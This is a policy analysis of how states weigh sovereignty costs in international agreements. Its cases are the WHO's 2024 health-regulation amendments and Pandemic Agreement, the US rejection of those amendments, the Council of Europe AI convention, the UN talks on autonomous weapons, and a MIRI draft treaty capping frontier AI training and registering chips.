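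After the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization (WHO) produced two texts that can be used to test both ideas. In June 2024 its governing body, the World Health Assembly, amended the International Health Regulations, which cover how countries detect, report and respond to outbreaks. In May 2025 the Assembly adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement.

### Consent by silence and consent by ratification

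According to the South Centre (2025), a policy institute of developing countries, health regulations bind every WHO member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by a deadline, whereas a treaty such as the Pandemic Agreement binds only the states that ratify it. The deadline for the 2024 amendments to the regulations was 19 July 2025.

Under the regulations, a government must therefore reject a change to avoid being bound by it. A 2022 amendment cut the period for rejecting later changes from eighteen months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected even that procedural change.

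### What the amended regulations require

The duties that most restrict governments date from 2005, when the Assembly rewrote the regulations after the SARS outbreak. A state must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency. The WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources. Its director-general can declare an emergency even if the affected government disagrees. But the WHO cannot enter a country without permission, and the regulations define its recommendations on matters such as quarantine or border controls as "non-binding advice".

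The 2024 amendments left that definition alone and made these main changes:

- The director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency", a new highest level of alert, under the existing procedure.
- Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations.
- The capacities that each state must build now include "addressing misinformation and disinformation".
- The WHO must help countries get vaccines and other health products in an emergency. States must support this work "subject to applicable law and available resources".
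- A new mechanism will coordinate funding, and a committee of member states will help governments carry out the regulations without punishing them.

Governments had made more than 300 proposals, some of them much more ambitious. One would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definition of WHO recommendations. Others would have narrowed the right of states to take health measures that differ from WHO advice. The United States and the European Union wanted a committee with more power over compliance, but African states won support for a gentler one. Negotiators dropped most of what would have reduced governments' authority, and the Assembly adopted the rest on the last day of its 2024 session.

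### What the Pandemic Agreement requires

The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO (2025) published as an annex to the Assembly's resolution, uses "shall" in many sentences, most of which are qualified.

| Subject | Duty | Room left to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Make and carry out plans for prevention and surveillance | Subject to national law and available resources |
| Publicly funded research | Adopt policies on contract terms that promote fair access to the resulting products | The state chooses the terms |
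| Emergency supplies | Consider setting some aside for countries in need | The duty is only to consider |
| Money | Maintain or increase domestic funding | "As necessary", and subject to law and resources |
| Reporting | Report periodically on progress | National law on confidentiality applies |
| Disputes | Seek a peaceful settlement | Arbitration only if both sides agree in writing |

Article 22 of the pandemic agreement denies the WHO "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a member's law or policies. Under the same article, the WHO cannot require a state to ban travellers, mandate vaccines or impose lockdowns. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, quoted the clause in full as proof that the agreement upholds national sovereignty. Members may also enter reservations compatible with the agreement's purpose and may leave after two years by giving a year's notice.

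In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the agreement is high on obligation in form but low on delegation and mostly imprecise. Article 12, on sharing pathogens, is an exception because it contains exact figures. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating manufacturers would sign contracts with the WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO, at least half of that as a donation.

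Article 12 also imposes one of the agreement's clearer legal burdens. Many countries have laws on who may take biological samples and on what terms, and members would have to review those laws so that conflicting rules no longer apply. This burden falls mainly on countries that control access to their biological resources, many of them poor, and American critics of the WHO hardly mention it.

### The vote and the missing annex

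A committee of the Assembly approved the Pandemic Agreement on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it the next day. Iran, Israel, Italy, Poland, Russia and Slovakia were among the states that abstained. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part.

No state has ratified the agreement because Article 31 keeps it closed for signature until the Assembly adopts an annex with the detailed rules on pathogens. After that, it needs 60 ratifications to take effect. A working group was supposed to deliver the annex to the Assembly in May 2026 but missed the deadline. The following month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government for the world to "finish what it started".

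The talks resumed in September on questions such as which pathogens the system should cover, what a country must do when it detects one, and which laboratories and databases should take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reported that agreement was growing but there was no consensus, and that some delegations felt the stakes were too high to rush. In November Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Governments then committed to finishing the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*).

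This delay comes mostly from a dispute over samples and vaccines, and has little to do with fear of WHO orders. Developing countries want assurance of vaccines in return for their samples, while countries with large drug industries want fast access to samples on terms their companies will accept. Article 12 recognises each state's sovereign right over its biological resources, which gives the countries with the samples something to bargain with. It also requires every part of the system to start at the same time so that neither side has to go first, a protection the 1946 plan for atomic energy did not give the Soviet Union.

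### The American rejection, claim by claim

On 18 July 2025, a day before the deadline, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr, and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that the United States rejected all the 2024 amendments to the regulations. The formal note to the WHO gave no reasons. The secretaries explained the decision in a joint statement, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published that day, and HHS gave reasons in a longer release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025). News reports, including Channels TV's *Trump Pulls US From World Health Pandemic Reforms* (2025), quoted the secretaries' warning of "unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy".

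| American claim | Amended regulations | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The WHO could order lockdowns and travel restrictions | WHO recommendations remain non-binding advice | Wrong |
| Countries must adopt digital health documents | Documents may be digital or non-digital | Wrong |
| The WHO gains new authority over pandemic declarations | The director-general can declare a "pandemic emergency" | Right, although the power to declare an international emergency is older |
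| The WHO gains a role in "equitable access" to health products | The WHO must facilitate access, and states must help within their own law and resources | Right |
| Countries must build capacities that could stifle scientific debate | Countries must be able to address misinformation | Partly right, since the duty exists but its content is open |
| The wording is vague | "Equity" and "solidarity" are guiding principles without definitions | Right |
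| The amendments would bind the United States even outside the WHO | They bind any party that does not reject them in time | Right |

The most alarming claims about the pandemic agreement and the health regulations are wrong, and the accurate ones concern modest duties or loose wording that would not by themselves justify talk of ceding sovereignty.

Kennedy and Rubio also complained that the amendments did too little about the WHO's exposure to political influence during outbreaks, above all from China. They were in effect demanding a stronger and more independent WHO, but the obvious remedy, letting investigators enter a country without its permission, would also apply to the United States. The US Senate had taken a similarly one-sided position on chemical inspections in 1997.

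The United States could also have addressed its narrower objections without rejecting all the amendments. Switzerland accepted them but entered a reservation on the misinformation clause, citing freedom of expression, the media and science. The United States rejected the whole package instead, which suggests that particular clauses were not its main concern.

American policy had also reversed. *U.S. Rejects International Health Regulations Championed by Biden, With Italy and Israel*, published by C-Fam, an American advocacy group that opposed the amendments, notes that the Biden administration first proposed amending the regulations. The United States submitted its proposals in January 2022, and the Assembly adopted the final text by consensus in June 2024, according to a European Union decision. Thirteen months later, a new administration rejected that text. It had already decided to leave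 the WHO, so it might have rejected almost any amendments.

### Rejections in other countries

Eleven of the 196 parties had rejected the amendments by the time they took effect in September 2025, according to New Vision, a Ugandan newspaper. That count overstates the opposition, because seven of them (Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines) rejected the amendments only because their parliaments or other domestic procedures needed more time. Germany told the WHO that it "greatly regrets" the step and would reverse it once its legislature had finished. These seven cases fit the ratification explanation for reluctance better than the sovereignty one.

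The other four were Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States. Their objections appear to be political, but their official notes contain little explanation. Israel referred only to "current circumstances", and Italy's health minister gave no reason. 9colonne's *USA and Italy refuse to sign amendments to International Health Regulations* reports that Italy had strong reservations about the amendments' content.

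Other governments treated the amendments as routine. Britain reviewed them across departments and accepted them all, according to a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament. France, Hungary, Ireland and South Africa were among those that accepted but asked for up to another year to adjust their laws. Few governments rejected the amendments, but silence counts as consent, so some may not have weighed the text or approved of it.

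### The case for caution

A careful objector can concede that the WHO has no power to order a lockdown and still have reasons to worry.

Vague duties can grow after a country accepts them. The regulations require each country to be able to address misinformation but do not define the term, and a future committee could recommend what that involves. The Pandemic Agreement allows its members to give the WHO secretariat new functions. They can also adopt technical annexes that bind every member that does not object within six months. The United States has had this problem with a treaty on consular relations, which later led to international rulings on its death-penalty cases.

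The consular treaty came with a court that could rule against the United States without its agreement in each case. Neither health text has such a court, arbitration is voluntary under both, and their committees can only make recommendations. Ordinary amendments to the Pandemic Agreement bind only the members that accept them. The sovereignty objection is stronger for the regulations, because their amendments bind governments that do not opt out within ten months. Seven governments could not complete their domestic procedures in that time. The short deadline puts pressure on parliaments, and it supports the American complaint about too little public debate better than anything in the amendments themselves.

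Informal pressure is also a sovereignty cost. A government that departs from WHO advice in a way that seriously disrupts international traffic must tell the WHO within 48 hours, explain its reasons, and review the measure within three months. The WHO may ask it to reconsider. Declaring a pandemic emergency would also give the WHO a prominent platform for pressing governments.

Experience suggests that large states can withstand this pressure. In early 2020 the WHO advised against travel restrictions to stop the new coronavirus, and the United States and many other countries imposed them anyway. A poor country that depends on outside help for vaccines may find it harder to ignore the WHO's advice, but the governments that objected most strongly were not in that position.

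**Domestic agencies may defer.** Officials may copy WHO advice into national rules because it saves work or shields them from blame. Authority would then shift in practice without a change in the law. This is probably the best argument of the three, because no treaty disclaimer can prevent this deference. But it is a poor reason to reject the amendments, because countries that do so are still bound by the earlier regulations, and their agencies can still follow WHO recommendations. A legislature that objects can forbid its agencies to adopt WHO advice without its approval, whether or not the country accepts the amendments.

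### Legal and perceived costs

A legal sovereignty cost is the lawful choice or authority that a state gives up, which anyone can check against the agreement's text. A perceived sovereignty cost is what a government or its voters expect to lose. This may include real losses that the text does not mention, such as pressure and deference, and losses that the text rules out.

The amendments would have placed only a small legal burden on the United States. It would have had to name a coordinating authority, maintain capacities that a rich country presumably already has, and support access to health products as far as its own law allowed. The perceived burden was far greater, and it changed with the administration while the text stayed the same.

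Perceived costs explain the American refusal better, but inferring them from the refusal would be circular. A better test is whether objections weaken when the text becomes milder, and in this case they did not. Negotiators kept WHO recommendations non-binding and wrote a clause into the treaty that explicitly rules out lockdown orders, yet American officials continued to warn of such orders.

The WHO itself seems to have been the main target. HHS quoted members of Congress in support of the rejection. Senator Ron Johnson denounced "incompetency and corruption at the WHO", and Congressman Chip Roy wanted to leave the organisation and end its funding. Congressman Andy Biggs praised Kennedy's stand against the Pandemic Agreement, which was not the text Kennedy had rejected. Distrust of an institution can be reasonable, but careful drafting does little to relieve it, and a measure based on an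 agreement's design would miss it.

### Whether security is special

The American statements on health were as uncompromising as the Heritage Foundation's on defence, and American officials have used similar language about AI governance, so strong sovereignty objections are not confined to military matters. This counts against a narrow version of the claim about security, but less against Bradley and Kelley's version, which includes relations between a state and its citizens, along with territory, among the most sensitive subjects. School closures and compulsory vaccination concern those relations, so people who wrongly believe that the WHO could impose them have reason to object fiercely.

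The subject of an agreement does not by itself determine how much power states give to outsiders. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have accepted that foreign inspectors may demand entry to any site, whereas members of the WHO can refuse a visit by its experts during an outbreak. Governments gave outsiders more power in arms control, presumably because they gained more from seeing their rivals disarm.

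States also lose more by refusing some agreements than others. A state that rejects an arms treaty may give up limits on its rivals' weapons. The United States lost much less by rejecting the health amendments, because other countries still had to report outbreaks to the WHO, and the earlier regulations still entitled it to share in that information. When a state loses so little by refusing, even a small or imagined loss of authority can be enough to make it refuse, so the strength of the American objection is weak evidence of the size of the sovereignty cost.

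Arms agreements pose security risks that the health texts mostly do not. An outbreak report rarely helps an enemy plan an attack, and a government that regrets accepting a health rule can usually withdraw without weakening its defences. Better drafting can reduce the risk from inspections, as managed access provisions do, but it could do little about American distrust of the WHO.

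## The Council of Europe's AI convention and the autonomous weapons talks

The health agreements lay mostly outside national security. AI has uses both inside and outside it, and governments have negotiated about the two separately. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty that leaves out security and defence. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which deal almost entirely with those subjects, began in 2014 and have not produced a treaty.

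The sovereignty costs explanation would predict this contrast, but so would some rival explanations. The two negotiations also had different members and voting rules, so the outcomes alone cannot show which cause mattered.

### A binding treaty without security

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union, and is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its members drafted the AI convention with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. Russia lost its membership in 2022 after invading Ukraine, and neither China nor India took part.

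The treaty requires its members to ensure that AI systems respect principles such as equality, privacy and accountability, and that people harmed by these systems have a remedy. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the treaty does not expressly regulate economic and market matters. Article 3 determines which activities the treaty covers (Council of Europe Treaty Series, 2024).

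| Paragraph | Activity | What a member must do |
|---|---|---|
| 3(1)(a) | AI use by public authorities, or by companies acting for them | Apply the convention |
| 3(1)(b) | AI use by other private companies | Address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles or by "other appropriate measures" |
| 3(2) | Protection of national security | Nothing under the convention, provided that it respects international law |
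| 3(3) | Research on systems not yet available for use | Nothing, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| 3(4) | National defence | Nothing, since defence is outside the convention altogether |

The convention's exemption for national security is weaker than its exemption for defence. Under the national security clause, quoted by SecurityWeek, a member "shall not be required" to apply the convention, but its government could still choose to. Defence does not "fall within the scope" of the convention at all. The difference may be small in practice. A recital to the EU's proposed decision on joining, reproduced by EU Monitor, treats national security activities as excluded too.

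Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a blanket exemption that applies whatever type of body does the work. A company that builds surveillance software for an intelligence agency would therefore be exempt. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who considers the convention's duties "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and doubts that anyone could enforce them.

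The convention's supervision is light. Members report to a Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the governments themselves, within two years of joining and periodically after that. There is no independent panel of experts, procedure for individual complaints or court, and members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice. In Abbott and colleagues' terms, the convention is high on obligation and low on precision and delegation, the rating they gave the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. That treaty later gained a strict protocol, so a weak framework can be a first step. However, the ozone negotiators did not have to reopen a security exemption.

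### Who wanted the exemptions

Press reports during the drafting said the United States, supported by Britain, Canada and Israel, was pressing for a treaty that covered only public bodies. The European Commission wanted it to cover companies too. Under the compromise in paragraph 3(1)(b), every member must do something about private companies, but each declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to them or use other measures, which can include existing sector laws and perhaps voluntary schemes. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* also traces the treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty.

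Both sides of that argument supported the national security clause. The recital notes that the EU's founding treaties make national security the "sole responsibility of each Member State". The EU's AI Act also already excludes systems used only for national security. The Commission, which negotiated for the EU, would have found it hard to promise anything on the subject.

The AI convention excludes national defence in almost the same words as the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949, so this was probably the easiest exclusion to agree on.

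Ten parties, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, signed the Council of Europe's AI convention on the first day, 5 September 2024. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. The convention takes effect only when five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe. Nine months after signing, the EU was still preparing to ratify. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), dated 3 June, contains the treaty text, and the EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) provides for declarations to accompany it. Ratification would have a very low sovereignty cost for the EU, because the EU would carry out the convention mainly through its AI Act. This agrees with Bradley and Kelley's view that the sovereignty cost depends on what a state would have done anyway.

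### Whether the exemption bought the binding form

A state that dislikes an agreement can be expected to try to narrow its scope before rejecting it, and the AI convention looks like a clear example. Governments that might have refused a treaty covering their intelligence services and armed forces signed one that left both out. The bargain over private companies is the best support for this reading. The United States reportedly asked for less coverage of them, obtained a choice about how to apply the treaty to them, and then signed.

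The Council of Europe's other treaties make the case less clear. For decades, its members have accepted binding duties that cover national security. The European Court of Human Rights rules on secret surveillance by intelligence agencies, and the modernised data protection convention of 2018 lets members restrict some rights for security reasons but no longer lets them exclude security matters entirely. European governments evidently did not need a blanket exemption to sign a binding text. Parties to the European Convention on Human Rights remain bound by it when their security services use AI.

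The exemption more plausibly widened the treaty's membership. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel are outside the European court's jurisdiction, and a treaty that covered their security agencies would have put those agencies under a kind of European supervision for the first time. Even this explanation has little evidence behind it, because a signature alone creates few duties and no government has published what it would have refused. The Biden administration signed for the United States, and a later president or Senate need not follow it.

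### Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW is mostly a framework, and its limits are in five protocols on subjects such as landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that separately accept it. The last protocol to ban a weapon was the one on blinding lasers, in 1995.

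CCW parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2021 the previous review conference, held about every five years to assess the treaty, ended without progress after Japan, the United States and others blocked a move towards binding measures, The Japan Times (2021) reported. The parties also need consensus on their own working arrangements, and in 2024 Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complained that they could not even agree on their rules of procedure. The 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, and delegations skipped the general debate.

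The UN General Assembly decides by majority, and most of its members have voted for resolutions on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots counted 161 states in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026, the last figure from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Russia and the United States voted against the 2025 text, and India voted against the first such resolution in 2023.

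These votes overstate support for a treaty. The resolutions are not binding, and the 2025 one only called on CCW parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation". By November 2026 about 100 states wanted legally binding rules, according to *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. About sixty governments apparently voted for the resolution but did not support a binding text.

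### The text of September 2026

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts had a mandate to draft "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Its chairman, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft known as the rolling text after each round. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings.

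The definition caused most of the difficulty. The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a person intervening. The chairman explained the final wording in a session for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, and the group had considered and dropped proposals based on purpose. It covers a drone sent to find and attack anything in a class of targets, choosing among them by itself, but not a weapon sent against a particular formation that an officer has picked out.

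A test based on capability is harder to evade than one based on purpose, but it restricts states that already own capable weapons more, since it covers systems whose operators normally approve every shot. ICRC (2026), a working paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross on the July draft, called the definition essential and urged governments not to narrow it.

The report also affirms that the laws of war apply, lists related prohibitions, requires human judgment and control, and sets out measures to reduce risk and keep people accountable. At a preparatory meeting the following week, the chairman called the report "a monumental result", according to the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that the group had deleted important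 paragraphs. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on human control and of ethical considerations.

The elements contain no inspectorate, no reporting body and no court. Whatever governments objected to in the autumn of 2026, it was not delegation.

### What governments said

Most of the quotations below are from the UN's automatic transcript of the September preparatory meeting. The transcript relies on interpreters for speeches not given in English. Turkey's quotations are from the experts' final session. The source for the American preference for national controls is *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), the news site Bot Mutiny's summary of reporting by the Guardian.

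| State | Loss of authority | Military advantage | Existing law suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Methods of human control "should be left up to states to decide" | Such weapons have "big advantages", which Russia presents as a way to reduce harm in war | The laws of war are "fully applicable", and Russia sees no "convincing arguments" for new limits |
| United States | Each state should impose its own controls | No reason stated | Talks should keep "clarifying how IHL rules apply" (IHL is international humanitarian law, the laws of war) |
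| India | States should discuss how they apply the agreed elements nationally | States "inhabit different security realities", and rules should not impede legitimate research | No claim that existing law is enough, but India wants more deliberation first |
| Turkey | No duty to share "source code or training data sets" | States must stay free to pursue research, development and industrial work | The text sets no "new legal standards beyond existing IHL" |
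| China | No reason stated | No reason stated | No such claim, since China supports "continuous development of rules" |

Britain also welcomed the September report, but it has previously argued that existing law is sufficient and did not join the states calling for a negotiating mandate. China's position is the least clear of the five in the table. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In September 2026 it asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus, which commits it to nothing and leaves other governments to reject a mandate.

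Governments seldom admit publicly that they want a weapon for its military value, so the middle column probably understates that motive. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), reports that Russia and the United States want "a freer hand" to develop high-tech weapons. Russia comes closest to admitting the military motive itself. Its claim that autonomous weapons would do less harm to civilians may be sincere, and better targeting could make it true, but better targeting would also make the weapons more useful in battle.

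The claim that existing law suffices is the easiest to test. A government that believed it and had no other concern should have no reason to oppose a protocol that merely restated the law. Turkey's statement shows why governments might still resist. Turkey accepted the report's statements that states "must" do certain things only on the understanding that each "must" reflected duties a state already had. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one of the main treaties on the laws of war. It also rejected any treatment of the wording as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

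A government that says the law is clear enough is therefore often also defending its right to interpret that law. Existing law leaves open how much human control a commander needs over a swarm of drones, and each army first decides for itself. A precise protocol would settle the question, and losing that discretion is a sovereignty cost even if no outside body is involved. On this reading, many entries in the table's last column belong partly in the first.

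Turkey's refusal to share source code is a separate concern, although the agreed elements did not require states to share it. The difference between a drone that needs a person's approval and one that does not may lie entirely in software, so any serious check on compliance with a treaty would have to examine the code. As with inspections of biological laboratories, this could expose secrets, because an inspector who could tell whether a weapon complied might also learn how to defeat it.

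### The review conference of November 2026

Support for a treaty had grown by the time of the Geneva talks. Forty-two states had called for negotiations in September 2025. By August 2026 the number had passed 70, including 66 CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiation in 2027. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty within a year.

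The conference ran from 16 to 20 November and then through the night. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the wording of the proposed mandate as delegates revised it. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and some of his account comes from corridor talk, but news agencies reported the same outcome.

| Time | Proposed mandate |
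|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument" to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
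| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, about 3.30 a.m. | "elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions |

Delegates agreed on the last version, which sets a deadline of 2028. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), another Reuters report, says Russia repeatedly took the floor on the Friday to raise objections and propose minor amendments. Reuters attributes the weak outcome mainly to Russia, while Løvold also blames the United States. One diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility". The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said people could see it as a glass half full or half empty.

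The changes fit the prediction that a state will soften the form of an agreement before abandoning it, although here the treaty's supporters made most of the concessions, to keep Russia in the talks. First they gave up the guarantee of a protocol, then the binding form, and finally the promise to negotiate. In September, Russia had accepted prohibitions in a report that left the legal status open, but it reportedly objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a mandate for negotiation.

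Russia therefore accepted much of the substance in non-binding form and refused it once it might become binding. Few cases separate legal form from content so clearly, but the test is still imperfect because Russia could expect negotiators to add stricter rules later, and several drafts would have allowed them to. Løvold also reports that the Russian delegation said it had no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that is true, Moscow had decided its position before delegates settled what the instrument would contain.

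### Consensus or the refusing states

Campaigners blame the consensus rule. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again drawing on the Guardian, reports that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a binding treaty and that the rule forced them to accept the weaker text. Under majority voting, negotiations would almost certainly have begun.

The majority has ways around the rule but has not used them. Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That takes 65 of the 128 parties, and 66 had already said they were ready to negotiate. Panama suggested in September that states look at this route. States can also negotiate outside the CCW, as they did to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. More than a hundred states joined each of those treaties, but the United States,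 Russia, China and India joined neither.

Many supporters of new rules have preferred to keep the talks in the CCW. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere. South Korea stressed the need to bring "all major states into the process". These governments seem to value the participation of the military powers more than a quick treaty without them, since such a treaty would leave most of the advanced weapons untouched. The consensus rule has kept the talks from producing a text, but many governments have put up with it because the leading states refuse to accept new rules.

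That refusal is harder to explain as a sovereignty cost than it first appears, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. Russia could have let the others write one and stayed out without giving up any legal freedom. It blocked the talks instead, which suggests that it feared how a protocol would affect states outside it. A treaty with a hundred members could stigmatize autonomous weapons, discourage allies and suppliers, and eventually support a claim that its rules had become customary law, an outcome Turkey took care to exclude. These are perceived costs, like the pressure some governments feared from the World Health Organization, but they are more substantial because of the weapons at stake.

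Military interest explains the pattern of support better than sovereignty costs do. India opposed a mandate to negotiate, while its rival Pakistan had joined the United Nations' *Working paper submitted by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland* (2025), which called for moving to negotiations. Both countries face the same legal text, and the obvious difference is that India has the larger defence industry and more to gain from an unrestricted arms race. The mine ban also supports this explanation. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew from it in 2025 and 2026. The treaty's demands on their authority had not changed since they joined, but the threat from Russia had grown.

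A treaty is also worth less when states cannot check compliance. None of the governments quoted here offered a way to verify whether a person had approved an attack, so a state that gave up autonomous weapons would have to trust its rivals to do the same. Russia and the United States might refuse for that reason even if they were not worried about losing authority.

Exempting national security helped states agree on the AI convention, but an autonomous weapons treaty with the same exemption would have nothing left to regulate. Most of the states that drafted the AI convention were also allies, and many were already subject to the European Court of Human Rights. The weapons talks include rivals, which partly explains why the two negotiations went differently. The difference would probably have been smaller if Russia and China had helped write the AI convention.

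## What a treaty limiting frontier AI would take from states

Neither the AI convention nor the weapons talks set out to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so no government has yet had to work out what it would lose under a binding limit. But researchers have drafted agreements with such limits, and the clauses of these drafts show which powers a state would give up.

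One of the most demanding drafts is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft would stop members from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely. That could take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist and that their numerical limits are guesses.

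### Who would run the agreement

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. The council could act only if both agreed, and either could veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff running the system day to day. In an emergency, the technical body's director-general could change the limits alone, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

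Under the MIRI draft, every member except the United States and China would give up lawmaking power. Amendments would take effect as soon as the council agreed on them, and other members could only make recommendations. Washington and Beijing could therefore change the obligations of France or India without their consent. A government that objected could only withdraw, whereas the International Health Regulations let governments reject an amendment within ten months.

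The United States and China would lose sovereignty in a different way. Each would give its main rival a veto, though neither would answer to an independent body. If Washington came to think the limits too strict, it could not relax them without Beijing's consent.

A related draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets almost the same limits but governs them differently. Its council would have fifteen seats, five of them for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and would take most decisions by majority. All members would vote in council elections. No state could veto the council's ordinary decisions, but any member could block an amendment to the treaty. The great powers would probably see a greater loss of sovereignty in this version, and most other states a smaller one, although the duties hardly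 differ.

The table shows who would gain authority under each of the other clauses of the MIRI draft, and what that clause would expose or change inside a member state.

| Clause | Who gains authority | Military secrets | Commercial secrets | Domestic law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training limits | American and Chinese inspectors, technical body | Military training runs above the reporting level | Training code and data | Ban on large training runs |
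| Chip register | Technical body | Location and size of defence computing | Companies' chip holdings | Powers to find and move private chips |
| Chip production | Technical body, council | Few | Output and customers | Controls on output and sales |
| Checks on chip use | Technical body | Work done at defence sites | Customers' work | Access to private data centres |
| Research restrictions | Technical body | Defence research on AI | Unpublished methods | Penalties, limits on publishing and teaching |
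| Challenge inspections | Council | Any suspected site | Any suspected site | Search powers |
| Protective actions | Any member | Few | Few | Few |
| Withdrawal | Council | Few | Few | Removal or destruction of private chips |

### Training limits

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses (FLOP). It bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves runs below 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, unrestricted. Between those limits, a developer would have to disclose its code and data, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspector at the site. The draft's commentary describes this middle band as requiring reporting but not approval, so the legal text is stricter than the commentary.

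Governments already license dangerous activities, so a treaty would mainly take away their sole authority to decide who gets a license. A French company training a medium-sized model in France would need a Chinese official's approval, and so would an American company in California.

Some models had already exceeded the upper limit when MIRI published it. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 had done so by mid-2025. Most of the models' developers were in a few countries, so the same cap would impose high sovereignty costs on the leading states and almost none on most others, as Bradley and Kelley's account would predict.

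### Chips

Within 120 days, each member would have to place every group of chips with more computing power than sixteen H100s in declared facilities. It would also have to send the technical body a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Private owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were, but smaller groups of chips might have to move. The US government might need to use its power to take private property for public purposes, with compensation.

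Scher and colleagues note that concentrated chips are easier to watch and to attack in a crisis, which they count as an advantage because it would deter cheating. But a defence ministry is likely to see the register as a list of targets held by a rival.

The production controls would fall mainly on a few suppliers, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Plants that the technical body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council could cap total output. Taiwan's status makes membership difficult, so the hope is that it would declare itself bound, as it has done with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would then carry one of the heaviest economic burdens with no formal say in the rules.

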